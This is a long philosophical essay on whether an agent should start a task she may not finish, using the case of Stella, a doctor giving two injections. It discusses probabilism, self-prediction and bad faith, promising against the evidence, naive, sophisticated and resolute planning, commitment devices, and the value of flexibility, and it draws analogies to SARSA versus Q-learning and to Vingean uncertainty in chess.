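Actualists seemed to excuse Stella for being unreliable, and probabilism might do the same. Cohen and Timmerman answer this objection by pointing to versions of the case in which she can't give the second injection after giving the first. In those versions she has no duty to give both because, uncontroversially, nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. They add that this holds even if her earlier free choices made her someone who can't finish. She might be responsible for her inability, but it would still be wrong to tell her to start.

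That answer doesn't cover the more interesting version, in which she is able to finish and has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. In the basic case, a conscientious doctor with p at 0.9 ought to start, because starting is worth +8, but Stella, with p at 0.2, ought to leave Bob alone, because for her it is worth -6. The two doctors may have the same skill and the same drugs, and differ only in how much they care about finishing. Stella then escapes the duty to begin Bob's cure because she cares less. This is very similar to the complaint against actualism.

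Probabilism does limit the excuse. When Bob would otherwise die, Stella has to start even if she has only one chance in a thousand of finishing. Once she has given the first injection, her record no longer matters, because she can simply decide to give the second, which is worth 20 more than omitting it. Probabilism also gives her a reason not to make herself unreliable. Suppose a drink at lunch would lower her p from 0.9 to 0.2, and that either way she can be counted on to take the better option in the afternoon. Staying sober is then worth +8 to Bob, while drinking is worth 0, since she would have to leave him alone. She ought not to have the drink unless it does at least 8 units of good in some other way.

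None of this helps with someone who has long been careless. Cohen and Timmerman mention in a footnote that their view could be combined with a form of hybridism, in which probabilism determines what an agent should do next and a separate "ought" covers what she owes. On this combined view, if Stella's p were 0.2, she would be right to leave Bob alone, but he could still complain that she had failed to give him a cure that was in her power.

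## Is it evasive to give a prediction of one's own conduct as a reason?

Stella may be right not to start treating Bob if she probably won't finish, but it sounds strange when she gives that as her reason. A colleague can say "Don't let her start, she won't finish" and mean it as ordinary advice. If Stella says the same about herself, Bob may well answer that whether she finishes is up to her.

White begins *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* with a man who has just come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. His friend tells him it would be better to save it or spend it on home repairs. The man agrees, but explains that he was only predicting what he will do, not saying what he *should* do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

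In another of White's cases, relying on a prediction seems sensible. A man would like to phone his mother on Mother's Day, but given how their conversations usually go, he expects he would say something cruel. So he sends her an email, which will disappoint her but hurt her less.

The gambler's forecast may be as accurate as the son's, but the gambler seems to go wrong by speculating about his own conduct when he could be deciding what to do. White calls this a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for the self-deception of people who deny their own freedom. But only the son's own choices would stop him from phoning his mother and being kind to her, so perhaps he is in bad faith too.

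White sees some truth on both sides. We have a responsibility to manage our faults, and we can hardly do that without predicting them. Yet it seems evasive to justify an act by citing wrongs we would freely commit later. The son faces this conflict because he would be directly responsible for the cruel things he said. If his cruelty were a compulsion, there would be no conflict, because he could take precautions against it as he would against an illness. Stella is in the same position as the son, since both injections are up to her and giving only the first is worse than giving neither.

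### What a decision can settle in advance

Berislav Marušić, who devised the case of the would-be marathon runner, thinks we shouldn't use evidence about ourselves to settle whether we will do something that is up to us. He calls doing so epistemic evasion, because we then treat the matter as if it were not up to us.

White replies that the son treats his tone on the phone only as something he can't settle *now*. The son suspects that he would abandon any resolution to be kind once his mother asked about his love life. He can believe this and still accept that he would be the one choosing to be cruel. White agrees that being unable to rely on one's own resolutions is a failing, but the son has to deal with it, and ignoring the evidence for it won't help him.

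In *Determining the Future*, Soteriou distinguishes predicting from deciding. A person can simply wait for an event she has predicted, even if it is her own act, but if she decides to act, she takes on a commitment that she has to remember to fulfil. The evidence limits what she can sensibly decide, but she still has to make the decision herself. The gambler is waiting to see what he will do with money he already has, although he could do something with it today.

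Soteriou also holds that a person can change her mind until she has carried out her decision, so the future stays open and she depends on the cooperation of her future self. This supports the son, who can decide this morning to be kind but can't bind himself to be kind this afternoon.

Citing unwillingness as a reason may still be somewhat evasive. White quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who finds it barely intelligible to answer "You ought to save the drowning child" with "I'm not gonna". White thinks Enoch's example shows that our reasons don't depend on what we are willing to do at the time of acting, since otherwise we could cancel a duty just by being unwilling to do it. But it doesn't follow that a *later* unwillingness is irrelevant to what we should do now.

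### Pierre's secret

Even if later unwillingness can matter, White thinks it would permit too much to let the agent put its probability into an expected-value calculation and accept the result. Suppose a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret, expecting him to keep it, but Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly tell it one day. He reasons that he may as well tell it now, when it would impress the popular crowd. Similarly, a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet expects to give it up before it does much good, so he eats the extra-cheese pizza at lunch.

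White thinks it would be just as bad if Pierre told the secret to cheer somebody up, so his selfishness isn't the whole problem. By emailing instead of phoning, the son avoids hurting his mother, which is what would have been wrong with phoning. Telling the secret later would be wrong mainly because it would betray Pierre's friend, and he doesn't avoid that by betraying her today.

White turns this into a rule about which reasons count. Suppose an agent is choosing between starting the best course, which she will probably not finish, and a second-best alternative. Some of the reasons for the alternative would still count in its favour if she could rely on herself to finish, but the reasons for the best course would then outweigh them. White calls these "ideally-defeated" reasons and gives them no weight. The agent may take the alternative if and only if the remaining reasons justify it, given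 the risk that she would start the best course and not finish.

To apply this to Stella, suppose that giving only the first injection is worth -5 instead of -10, and that she has a 40 per cent chance of finishing. Starting is then worth 0.4 × 10 - 0.6 × 5 = +1. Leaving Bob alone is worth 0, but it also gives her a free afternoon worth +3, so she should leave him alone if the afternoon counts. White's rule excludes the afternoon, because she would have to give it up to cure Bob if she could rely on herself to finish. So she should start. If her chance of finishing were only 20 per cent, starting would be worth -2, and she could leave Bob alone for his own sake. She would still enjoy the afternoon, but it would not be part of her justification.

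The same rule can permit a betrayal. If Pierre would otherwise blurt out his friend's secret later, when it would do far more damage to her reputation, he may tell it now to prevent that, even though protecting her reputation was never a reason against keeping the secret.

White's rule can forbid the act with the best expected results. When Stella has a 40 per cent chance of finishing, it requires her to do something worth +1 instead of something worth +3. White accepts that expected value isn't the only thing that matters. He also notes that the rule would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value such as total happiness, a view he finds implausible. Classical utilitarians hold that view, so they must count Stella's afternoon. They can still criticise Pierre if he exaggerates how likely he is to tell the secret, or forgets that his friend benefits from every extra year he keeps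 it.

### Resolving against the evidence

The son gives up on the best course, but people often resolve to do things they will probably fail to do. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) describes a smoker who decides to quit. He throws away his cigarettes, tells his family he won't smoke any more and moves his dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But he has read that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good, and he has no reason to think he is different. Should he believe he will succeed?

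Marušić thinks two plausible principles conflict here:

- The evidentialist principle: if we have evidence that something is likely to be false, we shouldn't believe it.
- The seriousness condition: a decision is serious only if we believe we will do what we are deciding to do.

Marušić also thinks a promise is sincere only if we believe we will keep it. If the smoker follows the evidence, he has to say something like "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail", which sounds half-hearted.

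He could avoid the conflict by never making such decisions, but Marušić points out that people would then have to give up many of their most important commitments, such as looking after their elderly parents. He could also intend to quit without believing that he will. Marušić thinks this is irrational if he also believes he will probably fail, because he can't consistently plan both for quitting and for carrying on.

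Marušić's own solution is to reject the evidentialist principle for matters that are up to us. On his account, something is up to us if we could fail only by ceasing to try, leaving aside possibilities that are irrelevant in the context. Quitting smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, since we might try as hard as we can and still lose to better candidates. He thinks that when doing something is up to us, our reasons for doing it can make it rational to believe that we will.

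Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, develop this with a runner who has an 80 per cent chance of getting a marathon place in a lottery and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running. She can make her decision to run conditional on getting a place, but it would be absurd to make it conditional on her running. She can also make it conditional on not injuring her ankle, but not on still wanting to get out of bed that morning. An injury would give her a reason not to run, whereas simply wanting to stay in bed would not.

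Someone predicting an election tries to reach a conclusion that matches facts independent of her reasoning, but when she decides to run a race, her reasoning is supposed to make the conclusion true. Marušić and Schwenkler therefore think she can reasonably conclude that she will run even if the evidence doesn't support it. She should still use the evidence to judge how hard the race will be, whether it is worth the effort and how to train for it.

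They don't claim that she *knows* she will run. They compare her with someone who has done a long calculation correctly but can't know that her answer is right, because she has evidence that she often makes mistakes.

### Can the smoker set the base rate aside?

An evidentialist can point out that the smoker's doctor has the same statistics and should expect him to relapse. Marušić would answer that the doctor doesn't get to decide whether he smokes. That is true, but the people in the statistics also decided to quit, and many of them presumably had excellent reasons. Marušić himself says the relevant difficulty is the likelihood of failing *despite* a serious decision. The relapse rate already takes that decision into account, so the smoker can't improve his odds just by deciding to quit.

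This matters if failure would harm other people. If Stella concluded that she would finish because she had excellent reasons to, she would be putting the probability p of finishing at 1 when her record supported only 0.2. Her good reasons would not protect Bob from that error.

Marušić wouldn't advise her to do this. In an interview with Marshall, *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, he says that people who ignored all information about their likelihood of success would be "stupid". He wants Stella to consider how difficult finishing will be before she decides. But since he understands difficulty as likelihood of failure, weighing it against what Bob stands to lose is very close to an expected-value calculation. His view then differs from evidentialism mainly over what Stella may believe once she has decided to go ahead.

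Marušić also objects that if evidence limited what we may decide to do, a reason for acting would matter only to the extent that it helped predict that we would act. White answers with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green thinks that if he went in to confess, he would probably turn round and walk out without a word. It may still be right for him to go in, because confessing is so important. White treats the importance of confessing and the probability that Green will confess as separate factors in the expected value of going in.

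White's answer also suggests that someone can seriously try to do something without believing he will succeed. A smoker who thinks he will probably relapse can still throw away his cigarettes and sit in the non-smoking section, since both may improve his chances of quitting. Marušić thinks someone who expects to fail should plan for failure, but the smoker could do that too, for example by arranging to see his doctor if he starts again.

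Evidence about the particular person can also override the base rate. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, argues that our evidence often supports believing we will do things that we or other people have failed to do. Marušić mentions a story that Charles de Gaulle announced on television that he was giving up smoking. If the story is true, the average smoker was a poor guide to de Gaulle's chances. This is a reason to look for better evidence, but someone who looks and finds nothing special about himself is left with the base rate.

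### People who rely on a promise

Suppose Bob could go to another doctor who finishes nine treatments out of ten, while Stella finishes only one in five. If Stella promises to finish and Bob believes her, he makes a bad choice because of her promise.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that such promises needn't be irresponsible, because the promiser's practical reasons can help make it rational for her to believe she will keep her word. He tells Marshall that the person who receives the promise can take her at her word without treating it as evidence, provided she is trustworthy. Friends and spouses may often treat each other this way. But Bob has to find out whether Stella is trustworthy, and her record of finishing treatments is an obvious thing to check.

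Perhaps Stella should promise only to try. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, think that responsible people typically do this when they recognise a significant chance of failure. Marušić objects that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow, because the only way to fail is to stop trying. He thinks such a promise is close to bad faith, since it suggests that something outside the speaker's control might make him unfaithful. Stella could reasonably promise to try if the drug might run out. But if the danger is that she will lose interest, the same promise would mislead Bob about the risk he is taking.

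Brinkerhoff concludes that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. This seems right when only the promiser has the evidence, but less obvious when both people have it. Liberman (2020) accepts that we have a duty not to mislead people or let them rely on us to their detriment, but notes that the person we make a promise to doesn't always expect us to keep it. A couple on their wedding day may both know the divorce rate, so neither misleads the other by promising to stay. Stella could likewise tell Bob that she intends to finish the treatment but has finished only one in five like it. He could then decide whether to trust her.

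### Preventing a failing and excusing it

White's last case is Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes. She reasons that she will probably relapse, and that the pack will then save her $10. White's rule about ideally-defeated reasons doesn't exclude this reason, because saving money is compatible with quitting for good. But keeping the pack makes her more likely to relapse. Throwing it away is what White calls an agency-supporting act, one that helps her do what she has resolved to do.

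Expected value may be enough to explain Patty's mistake. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her and throwing the pack away makes her only one percentage point more likely to succeed, throwing it away is worth $100, ten times the price of the pack. White suspects that she also goes wrong by planning for her failure in a way that works against her resolution. Keeping an expensive ashtray would seem less objectionable, because it makes little difference to whether she relapses. He is unsure whether this calls for a further rule.

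The acceptable uses of self-prediction all help to prevent a failing or protect the people it would hurt. The gambler could use his forecast to justify asking his sister to hold the money, which would be a commitment device. The son can use his to justify sending an email instead of phoning. But if he phones anyway and insults his mother, he can't excuse himself by saying that he predicted it.

Stella may therefore decline to start because Bob would probably end up half-treated, but not because she would like the afternoon off. Her unreliability also gives her a reason to help Bob find another doctor. If she leaves him untreated without trying to help him find one, it is hard to believe she declined for his sake.

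## How should a series of choices be planned when the later ones are uncertain?

If Stella suspects that she will lose interest after the first injection, she could start anyway or leave Bob alone, but she could also ask a colleague to stand by or wait until she knows how busy her week will be. Decision theorists compare plans like these by drawing a decision tree, a diagram that branches at points, called nodes, where events can go in different ways.

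*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) uses three kinds of node. At a decision node, the agent must act. At a chance node, the possible outcomes have probabilities fixed in advance, as with a roulette wheel. At an event node, the outcome is uncertain but no probabilities are given, as in a horse race.

Stella's tree starts with a decision node, where she can leave Bob alone (worth 0) or give him the first injection. If she gives it, she reaches a second node, which leads either to Bob's cure (+10) or to his being harmed (-10). This will be a decision node when she gets there, but this morning it looks more like a chance node, or like an event node if she doesn't know p, her probability of finishing. The three standard ways of planning treat this second node differently.

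### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning

Suppose that this morning Stella wants above all to cure Bob, but after the first injection she will be tired and prefer to go home.

A naive planner chooses the path through the decision tree that looks best to her now and assumes she will follow it. A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last choice, rules out the branches she predicts she wouldn't take, and compares what remains. A resolute planner chooses the same path as the naive planner but keeps to it even when she would prefer to leave it.

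| Planner | This morning | This afternoon | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, expecting to finish | Goes home | -10 |
| Sophisticated | Leaves Bob alone | Has nothing to decide | 0 |
| Resolute | Starts, planning to finish | Finishes, though she would rather go home | +10 |

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz contrasted people who don't realize that they will abandon their plans with people who allow for it, either by binding themselves in advance or by making only plans they will carry out.

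Ulysses is the best-known sophisticated planner. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, he would most like to hear the sirens as a free man and then sail home, but he predicts that their song would make him stay on their island forever. So he has his crew tie him to the mast, and he gets home with some humiliation. Some philosophers think he is still not fully rational, because he does worse over the whole voyage than he could have done. But he has no better option than being tied to the mast, given what he would do if he were free.

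Few people seem to plan as Ulysses did. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* describes an experiment that recorded subjects' decisions and how they evaluated their options. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. Naive and resolute planners both start the treatment fully expecting to finish it, so if Stella feels sure of herself this morning, she can't tell from that feeling which of the two she is.

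### Hammond's stronger consequentialism

Decision theorists don't always use "consequentialism" to mean the ethical view. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes it as the assumption that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences. Peter Hammond's version is more demanding. If two decision trees offer the same consequences, the ones an agent's behaviour can lead to must be the same in both, even if the trees have different shapes.

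Suppose Stella had a machine with one button that gave Bob both injections, one that gave him only the first, and one that gave him neither. She would choose both injections, and Bob would be cured. Her actual decision tree has the same three possible consequences, but she must choose in two steps, and if she is sophisticated she leaves Bob ill. Her choices then violate Hammond's condition, although she chose by consequences alone each time. An ethical consequentialist can accept that both choices were right.

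Hammond's condition also excludes some people whose wishes never change. The economist Maurice Allais devised a set of lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents using a hundred numbered tickets. In one lottery you win $2,500 if you draw a ticket from 2 to 34. In another you win $2,400 if you draw one from 1 to 34. You might well prefer the lottery with the larger prize, since your chance of winning is only slightly lower, at 33 per cent instead of 34.

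Now suppose you choose only after learning that your ticket is between 1 and 34. You can have $2,400 for certain, or risk a 1 in 34 chance of getting nothing for an extra $100. You might now prefer the certain $2,400, even though you planned to take the risk and your desires haven't changed. The two trees offer the same consequences and differ only in when you choose, so Hammond's condition rules out preferring the larger prize in one and the certain prize in the other.

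Hammond also requires the agent to behave in each part of a decision tree as she would if that part were the whole tree, and her behaviour to vary continuously with the probabilities. He proves that anyone who meets all his conditions maximizes expected utility, which is expected value with results measured by the agent's own preferences. The ethical view doesn't imply this, because someone can believe that only results matter and still give extra weight to avoiding the worst of them.

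Edward McClennen and Mark Machina reject Hammond's argument because it assumes sophisticated planning. They think someone who decided on the larger prize beforehand could stick to her decision after hearing about her ticket.

### Why keep to a plan one no longer prefers?

The obvious objection to resolute planning is that it seems to require people to choose against their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if Stella cares about keeping her commitments, the values in her decision tree should already reflect this. She would then prefer to finish when the time came, and a sophisticated planner would predict this. If she doesn't care about her commitments, it is hard to see what would make her keep to the plan. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resolute choice may not think the agent is really free, at the later nodes, to choose by her preferences at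 the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes several attempts to supply a reason. McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves their concerns, even if it sometimes leads to an act that doesn't. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. You can keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin.

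Once the money is in your account, you have nothing to gain by drinking the toxin. You can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to form the intention to drink it. McClennen and Gauthier think you should form the intention and then drink, because only people who can keep to such plans get the million. Many philosophers find it incredible that drinking the toxin could be rational.

Michael Bratman offers a reason for keeping to a plan that is easier to accept. He thinks planners should consider how they will see things when the plan is complete, and should usually avoid changes they will regret. In Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings,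 so each increase seems worthwhile, yet the highest settings are agonizing. If he plans to stop at a comfortable setting, the regret he would later feel about going past it gives him a reason to stop there. Bratman's condition doesn't seem to support drinking the toxin, since hardly anyone would regret pouring it away.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They think he only has to stop in good time, not necessarily at a point he chose in advance.

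Stella has a simpler reason to finish than any of these people, because Bob will be harmed if she doesn't, even if she is tired by then. The defenders of resolute planning are right that she should give the second injection once she has given the first. But a good reason to finish doesn't guarantee that she will, so this morning she still needs to know how likely she is to do it. If she is almost certain to finish, a sophisticated planner would start, as a resolute one would.

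### The forecast that sophisticated planning needs

Ulysses is sure that he would stay with the sirens, so he can easily work backwards from that choice. Stella can do the same only if she has some idea of p, which requires the kind of self-prediction that philosophers dispute. Even Levi allows forecasts of later choices, but Stella's evidence may leave a wide range of possible values for p.

The range also gets wider as the series gets longer. Suppose a treatment needs ten more injections after the first, and Stella can say only that her chance of giving each one, if she has given all the previous ones, is between 0.9 and 0.98. Her chance of giving all ten is then between about 0.35 and 0.82.

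Possibilists also have a moral objection to relying on such forecasts. Louise (2007), in *Moral Demands and Not Doing the Best One Can*, considers someone deciding how much of her life to devote to helping others. If she commits herself to extreme sacrifice and succeeds, she does an enormous amount of good. But if she is like most people, she will fail and contribute only a modest amount, after much guilt and perhaps lasting damage to her relationships. A sophisticated planner would commit to the modest amount from the start. Possibilists say she would then be failing to treat herself as an agent.

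Louise notes that the same complaint might seem to forbid predictions about other people, since they are agents too. But suppose two people are drowning and one of two possible rescuers does nothing. It would be absurd for the other to save only one person because the idle rescuer *could* save the second. Louise thinks it is less obvious that we may predict our own later acts in this way, since we control them. For Stella, however, the problem is that a decision this morning may not control what she does this afternoon.

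An agent can also stop the tree before it reaches the choices that are too hard to model. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers trees cut short in this way, with the agent's own subjective evaluation in place of each missing part. Stella could directly estimate the value of starting, for instance from how well her previous patients did on average, without working out p. Some game-playing programs similarly use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a position is by playing out many sample continuations. Cutting the tree short makes the calculation manageable, but Stella would still be forecasting her own conduct from her record.

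### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose Stella can say only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value of starting is 20p - 10, so it lies between -4 and +4, while leaving Bob alone is worth 0. She can use any of several rules to choose without settling on one exact value of p, but they lead to different choices.

**Maximin** selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest value for starting is -4, so under this rule she should leave Bob alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule arguably much too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst case. If p were between 0.49 and 0.95, starting would be worth between -0.2 and +9, and maximin would still rule it out.

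A more flexible version, called **α-maximin**, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. If Stella gives the lowest a weight of α, starting is worth -4α + 4(1 - α), or 4 - 8α. She should start if α is below 0.5 and leave Bob alone if it is above. A higher α represents more caution, but the rule doesn't determine which α she should use.

**Minimax regret** selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret is how much worse it is than the best one available. If p is 0.3, starting is 4 worse than leaving Bob alone, and if p is 0.7, leaving him alone is 4 worse than starting, so the two options are tied. If she could raise the bottom of the range to 0.4, the largest regret from starting would fall to 2, and she should start under this rule. Under maximin she still should not, since starting could be worth -2.

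Levi's rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. It permits both options here, as does the liberal rule that Greaves considers.

Stella may also trust some probabilities in the range more than others. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin propose leaving out those in which she has too little confidence and applying maximin to the rest. If she had good grounds for discarding everything below 0.55, starting would be worth at least +1, so she should start. This seems sensible, but she has to judge how confident she is in each probability, which may be no easier than estimating p.

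None of these rules can make up for the missing evidence about Stella. She can use them to work out what follows from being more or less cautious, but Bob might reasonably want a say in how cautious she is, since he is the one who would be harmed.

### Paying for a commitment device

An agent may do better to change the decision tree with a commitment device, which is an arrangement that makes the agent more likely to carry out a later step or ensures that the step happens. Suppose Stella can pay a colleague to give the second injection if she doesn't, at a cost of 3. With this arrangement, Bob is certain to be cured, and starting is worth 10 - 3 = 7.

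| Option | Value if p = 0.3 | Value if p = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Start without the colleague | -4 | +4 | 11 |
| Start with the colleague | +7 | +7 | 0 |

Starting with the colleague is best for every p in the range, so all the rules lead to that choice. Starting without the colleague would be better only if 20p - 10 were greater than 7, that is, if p exceeded 0.85, so Stella only needs to know whether p is above 0.85.

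The table also shows that minimax regret can, oddly, rank two options differently once another is added. Starting alone and leaving Bob alone were tied until the colleague became available. Starting alone now has the larger regret, even though neither option has changed.

More generally, if using a perfectly reliable device lowers the value of finishing by c, starting with it is worth 10 - c. When p is between 0.3 and 0.7, this is always better than both alternatives if c is below 6. If c were 8, starting with the colleague would be worth 2. This would still be the best option under maximin and minimax regret, but Levi's rule would also permit Stella to start alone, since that would be worth 4 if p were 0.7.

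Real commitment devices can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes devices that use incentives from those that use force. Someone who can't seem to save for retirement might join a scheme that deducts money from her pay and penalizes early withdrawals, or promise a friend that she will save. These measures make saving more attractive, but she could still decide against it. Ulysses went further and used force, so that he couldn't act on his later wishes.

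If Bob has a probability q of getting the second injection under Stella's arrangement, starting is worth 20q - 13. With a colleague who makes q equal to 0.9, the value is +5, which is still better than starting alone anywhere in the range. Stella still has to estimate q, but a colleague with a long record of turning up may be much easier to predict than she is.

### Keeping options open

A device that guarantees the second injection is a bad idea if Stella might discover a good reason not to give it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob will react badly to the first injection. Giving him the second would then be worth -50 overall, while stopping would still be worth -10. If the colleague is bound to give the second injection whatever happens, starting is worth

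0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-50) - 3 = 1.

Suppose Stella starts alone and can be relied on to stop if Bob reacts badly. If p is the probability that she finishes when he doesn't react badly, starting is worth 0.9(20p - 10) - 1. This is +2.6 if p is 0.7 and -4.6 if p is 0.3. Keeping her freedom is better than using the device if p is above about 0.61.

A more careful arrangement, in which the colleague gives the second injection unless Bob reacts badly, does better than either. Starting is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-10) - 3 = 5. But this works only if they can say beforehand what would count as a good reason to stop and the colleague can recognize it.

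In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the value of flexibility in deciding whether to develop a natural area, when the damage would be irreversible and more might later be learned about the area's value. They argued that anyone weighing the benefits of development should also count the loss of the options it destroys. This holds even for someone who does not dislike risk.

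Stella's first injection is also irreversible, so she may gain by waiting. Suppose she will find out tomorrow whether her week will be quiet, in which case p is 0.7, or busy, in which case p is 0.3. If the two are equally likely, starting today is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (-4) = 0. If she waits, she can start only if the week is quiet, which is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. She should wait if the delay harms Bob by less than 2 and she has no better option, such as the colleague. Waiting would not help if she would learn nothing about herself by tomorrow.

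David Kreps gave a formal account of the preference for flexibility in 1979. A person with this preference may choose a restaurant that serves both fish and steak over one that serves only fish or only steak, because she doesn't know which she will want but trusts her later preferences. Ulysses would rather have fewer options, because he knows what he will want and thinks it will be bad for him.

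Agents therefore benefit most from keeping their options open when they will learn something important and can be trusted to act on it, and from committing in advance when they will learn little but may come to want something worse. If Stella might learn that the drug is dangerous and might also get bored, she has reason to leave herself free to stop because of the danger but not because of boredom.

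### SARSA, Q-learning and the cliff

Computer scientists face a version of this problem when they train programs by reinforcement learning. Two standard methods differ in how they estimate the value of an act. SARSA uses what the program will actually do next, while Q-learning uses the best thing it could do next.

Both methods keep an estimate Q(S, A) of the total reward that will follow if the learner takes act A in state S. After taking the act, the learner receives a reward R and arrives in a new state S′. SARSA then chooses the next act, A′, and changes the estimate as follows:

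Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) - Q(S, A)].

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, instead uses

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) - Q(S, A)].

Here α controls how far each new experience changes the estimate (it is unrelated to the α in α-maximin), and γ controls how much weight later rewards get. The formulas differ in only one term. SARSA uses the value of A′, the act the learner takes next, even if it is a bad one. Q-learning uses the highest value of any act available in S′, whichever act the learner takes.

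In a standard textbook example, a learner has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each ordinary step earns a reward of -1. Stepping off the cliff earns -100 and sends the learner back to the start. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but 10 per cent of the time it picks at random so that it keeps exploring.

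Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA finds a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Yet SARSA collects more reward per attempt during training, because Q-learning sometimes makes a random move off the cliff.

On the usual grid of four rows and twelve columns, the shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17. The edge route therefore saves 4 points if the learner doesn't fall. But it crosses ten squares directly above the cliff, and on each one the learner has a 10 per cent chance of moving at random, with a quarter of random moves going down. The chance of falling at least once in ten such steps is 1 - 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent, and each fall loses 100 points. The edge route would be best if the learner never moved at random, but at this rate the expected loss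 from falling is greater than the 4 points saved.

SARSA resembles the actualist side of the dispute about Professor Procrastinate, because it values a step by what the learner will actually go on to do, while Q-learning resembles the possibilist side, because it values a step by the best continuation available. In the basic injection case, Q-learning would value starting at +10 however often Stella went home. SARSA's estimate would move towards +10 after each treatment she finished and towards -10 after each one she abandoned, so over many treatments it would average about 20p - 10.

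A variant called Expected SARSA averages the values of all the possible next acts, weighted by how likely the learner is to take each, instead of using only the act the learner takes next. Probabilists recommend the same calculation to Stella. On the cliff task, Expected SARSA performs better early in training than either of the other methods.

The resemblance has limits. Q-learning's estimates correctly describe how well the learner could do if it always took the best act, and someone may want to know this if they plan to use the program later without its random moves. If random exploration gradually falls to zero, both methods end up with the shortest route. Similarly, the dispute between actualists and possibilists would make no difference to Stella if she became completely reliable.

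*On-Policy Learning* points out that SARSA's estimates also depend on how the learner explores, and gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. Going there may be part of the best route but dangerous for a robot that sometimes moves at random. If the robot began to explore more or less often, its old estimates would become inaccurate, just as Stella's record would mislead her if she had recently become more careful or careless.

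A SARSA agent learns that the edge is dangerous by falling off it, without needing a theory of its own behaviour. Falling does no real harm in a simulated grid. Stella could estimate p in the same way, but only by leaving some of her patients half-treated.

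## Can good results be expected from an agent whose actions cannot be predicted?

Stella needed the probability of one particular act, the second injection, because Bob's cure depended on it. But sometimes we can forecast a result without forecasting the acts that lead to it. Before IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers didn't know which moves it would make. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, anyone who could have predicted its exact moves could have played just as well by making them. Yet the programmers could be confident that it would beat almost anybody.

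Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what it will achieve. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor rejected one of his stories about greater-than-human intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

### A 400-point advantage

Chess ratings make the idea exact. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

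E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400)).

If D is 400, this is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games, perhaps with 82 wins and 18 draws. A 200-point rating advantage gives about 0.76, and an 800-point advantage gives about 0.99. The formula uses ratings, which come from past results, and no information about moves, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can use it to forecast the score.

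Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. At each turn you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. So you have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play much worse.

Suppose your probabilities are accurate and on every turn you assign a total of 5 per cent to moves that look bad to you. If we treat the turns as independent, Deep Blue and RandomBlue each have about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one such move in 40 turns (1 - 0.95⁴⁰). If Deep Blue makes one, it has probably found something you missed, so you should expect to do worse than you thought, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. Your expectations can differ in this way only because you can't calculate where every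 sequence of moves leads.

A doctor can be expected to do good even when her next act can't be predicted. Suppose that after the first injection, 60 patients in every 100 need a second one and the other 40 need a tablet, and that Stella can't tell which Bob will need. The specialist who takes over gives 60 injections and 40 tablets per 100 patients, and makes three mistakes of each kind. If the right treatment is worth +10 and the wrong one -10, handing Bob over to her is worth 0.94 × 10 - 0.06 × 10 = 8.8. A doctor who gave injections to a random 60 per cent of patients would be right only 52 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.4. Stella would forecast a 60 per cent chance of an injection from either doctor, but Bob can expect a much better result from the specialist.

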